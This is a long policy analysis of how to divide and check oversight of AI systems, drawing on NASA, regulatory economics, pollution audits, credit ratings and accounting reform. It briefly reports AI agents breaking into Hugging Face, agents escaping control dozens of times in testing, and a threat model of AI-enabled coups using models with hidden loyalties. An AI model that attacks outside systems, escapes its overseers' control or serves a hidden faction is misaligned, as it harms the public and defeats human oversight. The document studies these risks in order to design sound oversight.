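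The best rule also depends on how common and how harmful dangerous systems are. Suppose 10,000 systems come up for approval and 100 of them are dangerous. If two honest bodies must both approve, they let one dangerous system through and block 1,881 safe ones. Three honest bodies voting by majority let about three dangerous systems through and block 277 safe ones. The stricter rule stops 1.8 more dangerous systems but blocks about 1,600 more safe ones, so it is worth having only if a wrongful approval does more than about 890 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Wrongly approving a model that could help start a pandemic could easily do that much harm, but wrongly approving one that gives bad tax advice probably would not.

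These figures assume independent errors, and shared faults would shrink the benefit of every rule that uses more than one body.

No committee of agencies votes on AI systems today. A developer can release a model unless an authority with power over it objects, and that power usually stops at a border. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, each country can block access at home while others allow it. But if anyone can download the model, copies made in one permissive country can spread everywhere, so the result is close to the "either may approve" rule, whatever the strictest country decides.

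### Two shuttles

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlapping agencies, which reformers usually treated as waste, make a government more reliable, much as spare parts do for a machine. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, applied Landau's theory to NASA and extended it to cover two kinds of error, failing to act and acting wrongly. Having a backup makes a failure to act less likely, while requiring a second approval makes that failure more likely in exchange for a lower risk of acting wrongly.

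Agencies that handle risky technology face pressure to avoid both errors. Heimann's later book *Acceptable Risks*, which compares NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration, describes political superiors who tell an agency not to hold back important advances but also to prevent major accidents. An agency will tend to add checks after a disaster and remove them after a long run of delays.

NASA's launch procedure required approval at every level when the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching in the cold. Thiokol's managers overruled them after NASA's booster managers challenged the advice, and those NASA managers did not tell the officials who gave final approval about the objection. Approval by the upper levels added little because those officials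 relied on what the lower levels told them.

The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster asked for a safety office independent of NASA's programmes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle and its seven astronauts, describes how the headquarters safety office that NASA created in 1986 had no direct authority over safety work across the agency. That work still depended on the programmes and field centres for money. In 1990 Congress's auditors found that field-centre safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw, but NASA did not centralise the funding then or in the next 13 years.

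During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, engineers wanted photographs of the wing that a piece of foam had struck at launch. Managers had concluded that the strike was a maintenance matter before anyone had finished analysing it, and they did not authorise the photographs. The safety staff, whose job was to provide checks and balances, stayed silent.

A task force had proposed a remedy the year before, in which NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body would each hold a "key" to a launch. This is the "all must approve" rule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the idea imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch. Like Perrow, it warned that extra protective layers "are not always the best choice".

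The board instead put more weight on who controls the technical rules. It wanted an independent authority to set safety requirements and decide on every exception, so that a manager with a deadline could not waive them. As evidence it cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force without schedule or cost pressure. Launches under this system failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Different customers fly different rockets, so independent checking may explain only part of that gap.

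### What became of NASA's technical authority

NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer and asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assess the risks. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) identified four general ways the authority could fail. It could approve unsafe decisions, forbid safe ones, take too long, or decide well but have no effect on what NASA built.

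The group then simulated the shuttle programme 200 times, varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although its effectiveness slowly declined as success led to complacency. In the others, it started well and then collapsed. It had too few resources or too little support to keep up with safety problems. It lost credibility, and its overwhelmed staff began granting exceptions to keep the shuttle flying.

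The 75% is a share of simulated runs and does not estimate the odds that a real authority would succeed. The structure of the model reflects the researchers' own view of NASA, and the authority's own programme paid for part of the work. Two of its findings are still useful for anyone designing an AI overseer:

- The senior engineers had separate budgets and managers, but the people who supplied them with information also worked for the projects under review. An AI regulator with a protected budget would have the same weakness if all its test results came from developers' staff.
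- When problems arrived faster than the authority could investigate them, it became a bottleneck. Dulac and colleagues saw this as a reason to spread technical decisions among more people.

The original design did not last. Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007) noted in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* that NASA was changing its structure so fast in the summer of 2005 that models based on its March plan already needed updating. NASA later gave technical authority to engineering, safety and medical officials whose chain of command ran outside the projects. It had also created a centre for independent testing and review, staffed with specialists from across the country.

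The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had dealt with a remaining foam hazard. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither appealed, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. Managers had heard the objections this time, unlike in 1986, but the objectors had no power to block the launch. Their independence gave Griffin better information, but he was still the one person whose mistake could be fatal.

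After the Columbia accident, the shuttle flew 22 times without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

### The price of buying two regulators

NASA's problem was pressure from schedules and budgets. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied a different threat, a firm that tries to buy its regulator's silence, in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). They built on Tirole's model of how much a regulator must be paid to report honestly.

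A single regulator who discovers both of a firm's two secrets knows how much the firm would gain from her silence and can demand a bribe to match. Laffont and Martimort consider dividing the job between two regulators, each of whom discovers only one secret. Neither then knows how much her silence is worth to the firm, because that depends on whether the other secret stays hidden too, and she doesn't know what her colleague has found. This makes corrupt bargains harder to strike, so the public can deter them with smaller rewards for honesty.

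Giving two regulators the same proof has a simpler advantage, which is that a developer must silence both. In the earlier invented example, a developer would gain $500 million from a tester's silence, and the tester needed a $5 million reward to stay honest. If a second tester has the same proof, the developer has to split its $500 million between two offers, and a reward of just over $2.5 million for each tester is enough to make the bribery fail. The public pays about the same in total, but the developer now has to find two people willing to break the rules, and either can expose the scheme.

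Both advantages depend on the regulators acting separately. If they meet often, share a boss or hope to work for the same developer, a single corrupt deal may cover both. Separation also has a drawback even when nobody is corrupt, because an honest regulator who sees everything can do at least as well as two who each see part. For example, one agency might test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses while another tests its hacking skill, and both might miss that the model could break into a company that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

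### Guards who rely on one another

After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make the plants less secure, for reasons that apply to many kinds of overseer.

Adding a guard also adds a risk, because the new guard may be a traitor. If, for illustration, each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor is about 10% with ten guards and 18% with twenty. More guards still help if it takes several traitors to do harm, but not if one can open the gate. Developers face the same problem when they send copies of an unreleased AI model to outside evaluators, because each copy gives thieves another place to steal it.

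Oversight bodies may also work less hard because they expect others to catch what they miss. If two bodies would each miss 10% of dangerous systems when working alone but about 32% when relying on each other, together they miss about 10%, the same as one body working alone. The pair would cost twice as much and would probably block more safe systems.

Extra safeguards may also lead people to take bigger risks because they feel protected. Each joint in Challenger's boosters had a second rubber ring in case the first failed to seal. Thiokol's final advice to launch relied partly on that backup, but the cold had stiffened both rings.

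Sagan shows that redundancy can backfire but does not estimate how often it does. Overseers can rely on each other less by recording their verdicts before they see anyone else's and by naming an owner for every check. In the faulty hacking tests of 2026, nobody was named to check the internet connection, and Irregular and its customers never confirmed which of them had closed it.

### One centre or many?

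Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, produced the best evidence for dividing authority among many centres. In the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small police forces into large ones, she and her colleagues compared forces in and around Indianapolis. People served by small suburban forces reported better service than people in similar neighbourhoods served by the big city force. Later work in 80 metropolitan areas found that a mix of small, medium and large forces generally did better than one or two large ones. Small forces were good at patrolling, while large ones were better suited to running crime laboratories.

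Ostrom called such arrangements "polycentric". Each centre can try something different and copy what works elsewhere, and if one fails, the others can keep working. The analogy with AI is limited, because residents can see how well their local police respond but can't see how well a regulator tests a model. Bad policing in one suburb also does limited harm to its neighbours, whereas one country's failure to stop a dangerous model could harm every country.

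Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, apply the polycentric idea to AI. They argue that some advanced systems now hold power in their own right and propose treating them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They base this on what the systems do and make no claim that AI is conscious. Their remedy, which borrows from federal constitutions, would split authority across several levels and centres and have each of the four actors face checks from the others.

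Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also severely criticize the way authority is already divided. Regulators treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, depending on which law they enforce, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call the result an "incoherent patchwork". They think dispersing authority requires a design. Their argument is mostly conceptual and assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy.

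*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, supports dividing authority because AI could help a small group seize power. People who seize power by force have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can defeat them. If AI systems could do that work, a small group might no longer need anyone else. The group could be a government's leaders with systems loyal to them, a few executives who had built hidden loyalties into a model, or anyone with exclusive access to the strongest systems. On this account, it is dangerous for the same few people to control both the systems and their oversight, however well-meaning they are at first.

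OpenAI has also argued for distributing power, by which it meant giving many people access to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist as preferring a future in which "power is broadly distributed". Wide access is also how OpenAI makes its money, and it doesn't divide oversight, because a company can make its models available to everyone while a single weak agency oversees it.

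Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the cases for and against a single international body in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). One body could carry more political weight than many small ones. It would also save poorer countries from having to send delegates to every forum, and stop states and companies from taking each dispute to whichever forum suits them. But a central body may be slow to set up and change, and a treaty strict enough to matter may attract few members. They concluded that a well-designed body could be valuable, but locking in a bad one could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

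Their warning fits the capture figures in the table, where a single decision-maker captured by a developer approves every dangerous system. The case for one body is strongest where countries need the same information or minimum standard, and weakest where somebody has to decide whether to act against a powerful company. Ostrom's police forces suggest a compromise, in which several authorities share a well-equipped laboratory but keep separate powers to act on its findings. The laboratory would then be a single point of failure, so they would need a second one to recheck a sample of its work.

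### Which authorities acted in 2026?

American policy in 2026 offers a partial test. The White House relied on a voluntary accord and on a Super Intelligence Force with no announced power to halt a system. If Washington had been the only authority, developers would have faced little compulsion. Others did act:

| Authority | What it did | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, then sued | Evidence, and changes in conduct if a court agrees |
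| At least eight other states | Sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users | Remedies that a court grants |
| Federal Trade Commission | Demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents | Answers, and possibly enforcement later |

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance, order it to change, and make it give up any profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the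 suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

California sued under old, general law, much as Dickinson recommends. Public nuisance and unfair competition claims don't require an AI statute or federal permission, but the suit came after the attack and may take years to resolve.

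The state tried to get evidence from OpenAI. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His complaint describes OpenAI's answers as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) summarises this as an accusation of stonewalling. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A state that meets this kind of resistance can ask a judge to order disclosure, while an outside evaluator could only complain or leave.

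California also had a financial reason not to sue. AI-related venture investment in the state reached $366 billion for 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. That money helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Depending so heavily on two companies makes a state vulnerable to capture, yet California's attorney general sued one of them. The attorney general is elected separately from the governor, which may have made the decision easier. We can't tell from one lawsuit how often a state would resist such pressure, and an attorney general may also sue because the case is popular.

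Duplication is harder to measure than the benefits. OpenAI has to answer federal demands and state subpoenas while defending itself in several courts, and some of its safety engineers are presumably spending time on documents instead of safeguards. But the cases overlap less than one might expect from their number. The other states allege that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, while California's suit concerns agents that attack outside computers. An agency built to handle one of these problems might well have neglected the other.

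Authorities would come into conflict if two courts ordered incompatible changes, or if one state demanded a restriction that made a model less useful everywhere. A company can't easily run a separate research environment for each state, so the strictest order would tend to apply nationwide. This would have the same effect as the "both must approve" rule, which leads to more wrongful blocks. Authorities could avoid much of the waste by agreeing on one format for incident reports and sharing evidence, as long as each remained free to reach its own conclusion.

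### One president over the federal agencies

Dividing federal oversight among several agencies protects the public less if one person can dismiss all their leaders. For ninety years, American law limited that power. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress then set up many other agencies in the same way.

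The commission was also divided internally. It typically had five members, three from the president's party and two from the other, as BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* explains. Minority members could see the evidence and object in public. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her firing in court.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that the restriction on firing commissioners violates the separation of powers. The law firm Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) confirms that the court overruled the 1935 decision outright. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, as quoted by Texas Standard, that "Subordinates who exercise the President’s power are subject to removal by him". His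 reasoning rests on accountability to voters, who can remove a president but can't remove a commissioner the president is unable to fire.

That is a serious argument, and it applies to AI, because a president needs the power to replace an agency's leaders in order to correct an agency that industry has captured. But the same power lets a president capture the agency. Justice Elena Kagan warned in 2025, when the court let Slaughter's dismissal stand for the time being, that the president could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence".

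Suppose a president presses two federal agencies to pass one dangerous system in ten, and both comply. The agencies still review the rest independently, and 1% of those wrongly pass both reviews. Wrongful approvals then rise from 1% to 10.9% of dangerous systems (10% + 0.9 × 1%), and adding more agencies under the same president could not bring the figure below 10%. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman already helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so two of the federal bodies that might check each other share a leader as well as a president.

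The power to dismiss the commission's members has not stopped it from investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. It has not yet shown whether it would bring a case that the White House opposed.

Some federal bodies may keep their protection from removal. In a separate case, the court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, can stay in her post while her lawsuit continues. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls that ruling narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. Roberts acknowledged that some offices Congress creates, such as the courts and the Federal Reserve, do not carry executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An agency that could order a developer to withdraw a model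 would almost certainly count as exercising executive power.

Congress could still put a testing body in the legislative branch, alongside its auditors at the Government Accountability Office. That body could examine models and publish its findings, but another authority would have to act on them. State attorneys general can act on them without the president's consent, which makes them more valuable as a separate check after *Slaughter* than before.

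## Does independence change what auditors report?

Splitting authority among several bodies achieves little if they all rely on test results that the developer chose and paid for. Independent audits are meant to give them results they can trust. Paid auditors have checked factories, bonds and company accounts for decades, so there is good evidence on how much their findings depend on who hires them.

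### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences.

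Plants, auditors and the Board all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The Board reviewed the reports mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a replacement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved a random half of them to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

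- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

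Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible and were unlikely to attract attention.

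The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, about 44% of readings would have exceeded the limit if reported accurately, and auditors hid roughly two-thirds of these violations. Under the new system, they hid about one in seven.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

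Plants also polluted less once auditors reported more truthfully. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

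The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the Board to act on them. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

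### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts one by one, and some parts would probably fail alone. A central pool does little good if plants can still pick the most lenient auditor, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the cost of measurements. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and do no extra work, or pass some of it back to the plant.

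When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old one. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but it began everywhere at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check them there too.

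The accuracy bonus avoids a problem with Laffont and Tirole's reward for honest reports, which could tempt an auditor to invent alarming findings. Auditors in Gujarat's new system earned more when their readings matched a second measurement, and on average they still slightly understated pollution. But the bonus only works where a second body can measure the same thing, which is much easier with waste water than with an AI model's willingness to deceive.

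The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution controls. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the gains might shrink over a longer period, for instance if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### What India did next

Gujarat adopted a version of the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study, attributes the adoption to a history of court supervision, active citizens, and broad agreement among industry and auditors that the old system had failed. These conditions were unusually favourable, since an industry that profits from lenient audits would ordinarily oppose such a change.

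National rules followed in August 2025, but they are less clear about independence. The rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) call for random assignment, but they also list audits commissioned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. It also reports that almost half of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so the boards may have too few staff to act on honest reports.

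The market for carbon offsets still works much like Gujarat's old system. Companies buy offsets to fund projects that are supposed to reduce emissions elsewhere, and the project developers hire the auditors who confirm the reductions. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes a study of 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. Among auditors approved by Verra, the largest registry, and still active in late 2024, 64% had validated at least one of these projects. This suggests that the problem goes beyond a few bad firms, though it doesn't show how often auditors make mistakes, since a large firm may validate hundreds of projects.

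*Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) argues that more than 80% of issued carbon credits might not reflect real reductions. Verra replied that the research behind this criticism seemed to have "worked backward from a predetermined conclusion", according to REDD-Monitor (*Caveat emptor*). Giles told Mongabay that auditors may interpret evidence in their clients' favour without deciding to (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025).

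### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the highest grade. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold those securities in slices, called tranches, with different levels of risk. The bank selling a security (the issuer) paid an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate it. If one agency seemed likely to give a low rating, the bank could go to another.

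Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Many of the CDOs were bundles of these securities. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) counted 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Almost a third of them had been rated AAA.

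The bad ratings spread harm in a cascade:

1. Many investors bought the securities because of their ratings, without examining the loans.
2. Regulators had written ratings into their own rules. A bank could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and some funds could buy only securities above a certain grade.
3. When homeowners began to default, the agencies downgraded securities in bulk. On a single day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs.
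4. Investors sold securities that had lost their "investment grade" status. Prices fell, and financial firms around the world took losses.

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee report, describes the mass credit-rating downgrades and forced sales. Investors and regulators had both relied on the rating agencies' judgement, so neither added an independent check on the banks.

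Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that credit rating agencies' commercial interests biased their ratings. One found that an agency's team for monitoring existing ratings judged CDOs more accurately than its team for new business. The other compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies, and found that they differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

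But payment by issuers doesn't fully explain why the mortgage ratings failed. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, a mistake that an honest agency could have made. And issuers had been paying for ratings of ordinary company bonds since the 1970s, yet those ratings held up much better. One difference is that thousands of companies issued bonds, while a few banks brought the agencies most of their mortgage business, so an agency risked much less by annoying one company than by annoying one of those banks. Evaluators that depend on a handful of AI developers are closer to the position of an agency rating mortgage securities.

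Making investors pay for ratings wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. A fund that is allowed to hold only highly rated securities, but wants the better returns on risky ones, also benefits from a generous rating.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, which addressed the cascade. It did little to stop issuers from paying for their own ratings, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. The Senate panel wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to rank the agencies by accuracy. That would give an agency a reason to be accurate even if issuers still paid it.

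### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. An Andersen partner who enforced accounting rules too strictly for Enron could therefore lose the firm both fees.

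Carl Bass, a partner in an Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and in 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. The client was able to get an internal check on its auditors removed.

The external check was also weak. Large accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte passed Andersen in a review completed around the time of Enron's bankruptcy. Each firm had a reason to be lenient because it knew a rival would soon review it.

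Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm was left.

This was a severe penalty, and it makes the threat of another less credible. With only four large firms left, closing one would leave many big companies struggling to find an auditor. When prosecutors charged KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they agreed to defer the case in return for a large payment and changes at the firm.

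Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and replaced peer review of these auditors with inspection by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies and can fine auditors. A levy on companies and brokers funds it. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

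### Did inspection improve audits?

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used share prices to test whether public oversight of auditors made investors trust companies' reported profits more. When profits differ from analysts' forecasts, the share price should move more if investors trust the figures. After the first PCAOB inspections, this response grew by almost 20% relative to that of foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting.

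Other reforms and the shock of the scandals might also have changed investors' behaviour. But the researchers found a similar increase among clients of small auditors, whose first inspections the PCAOB spread over three years. The increase was also not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to reassure investors. The study's main weakness is that share prices reflect investors' beliefs about audits, which can be wrong. Two of the three researchers had also held posts at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study.

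Evidence from abroad measures audits more directly. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors the PCAOB can inspect with those whose governments bar inspection. Those open to inspection did better on several measures, including how often they warned that a client might go out of business, but countries that bar inspectors may differ in other ways. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a foreign auditor's first inspection improved its work even for clients not listed in the United States. Similarly, re-checks in Gujarat made auditors more careful even at plants under the old system.

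In 2010 the journalist David Hilzenrath called the PCAOB "slow to act, veiled in secrecy and weak". Its enforcement actions fell in 2025, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) announced a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest firms the PCAOB inspects.

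In June the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). These changes probably suit the audit firms, but they are far from enough to prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard. The decline in enforcement began before Logothetis arrived, and a former auditor may be unusually good at spotting a poor audit.

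### The cost of changing auditors

Mandatory rotation forces a company to change its auditor every few years, which seems an obvious way to stop the two becoming too close. Three former SEC chairmen supported it in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it.

A new auditor has to learn the client's business and is likely to miss things at first. In 2003 Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, reported that large accounting firms expected rotation to raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20%. In Italy, where rotation has long been compulsory, Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

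Gujarat's old rules also limited an auditor to three years in a row at any plant, and false reports were common anyway. Rotation makes the client change auditors but still lets it choose the next one, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency will find new clients more easily. Random assignment solves that problem, but, as with rotation, each new auditor has to learn the client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes time.

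### Five questions about any auditor

The table compares the arrangements by the features that seem to affect what auditors report.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Credit ratings before 2008 | US company audits since 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | The issuer | Independent directors |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The issuer | The company |
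| Who re-checks the work? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | Almost nobody outside the agency | The PCAOB |
| What can a bad auditor lose? | Its licence, on paper | Its licence, and in year two part of its fee | Mainly its reputation | Fines, lawsuits, the right to audit |
| Who sees the results? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The public | The public sees the audit opinion and part of each inspection report |

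Choosing an auditor and paying her are hard to separate, because whoever pays her can usually decide whether to hire her again. Paying in advance helps a little. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that a bank could not withhold the fee if it disliked the rating, though it could still take its next security to another agency.

**Re-checking** has the broadest support, with evidence from audits of both pollution and company accounts. The American evidence also suggests that re-checking can improve audits even when the client still pays the auditor. The re-checker must gain nothing from a favourable result, a condition that peer review among accounting firms did not meet.

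**Liability** works best when penalties are small enough for regulators to use. A regulator can cut a careless auditor's fee every year, but it can close one of four large firms only in a crisis. Reputation can also encourage accuracy if clients value it. Even under Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

Publication lets outsiders act when the regulator doesn't. Audit committee chairs told the PCAOB that its inspection reports help them compare their auditor with others. But the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This rewards quick repairs but leaves clients and investors unaware of the problems in the meantime. India's 2025 rules are stricter and treat any unauthorised disclosure of confidential project information as professional misconduct,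 so an auditor who finds a serious violation may have nowhere else to take it if the pollution board ignores her report.

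## How independent are the auditors of AI companies?

Some outside evaluators of AI models take no money from developers, which removes the conflict of interest that distorted audits in Gujarat. But developers still decide what these evaluators can see, and can limit what they publish.

### An unpaid evaluator and a right of approval

METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties can lead to cultural capture, but to show that they have, the critics would need evidence that METR is more lenient with Anthropic than with Anthropic's rivals.

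OpenAI had more direct power over METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication. The two sides informally agreed that the review would check for confidential material and would not interfere with the conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

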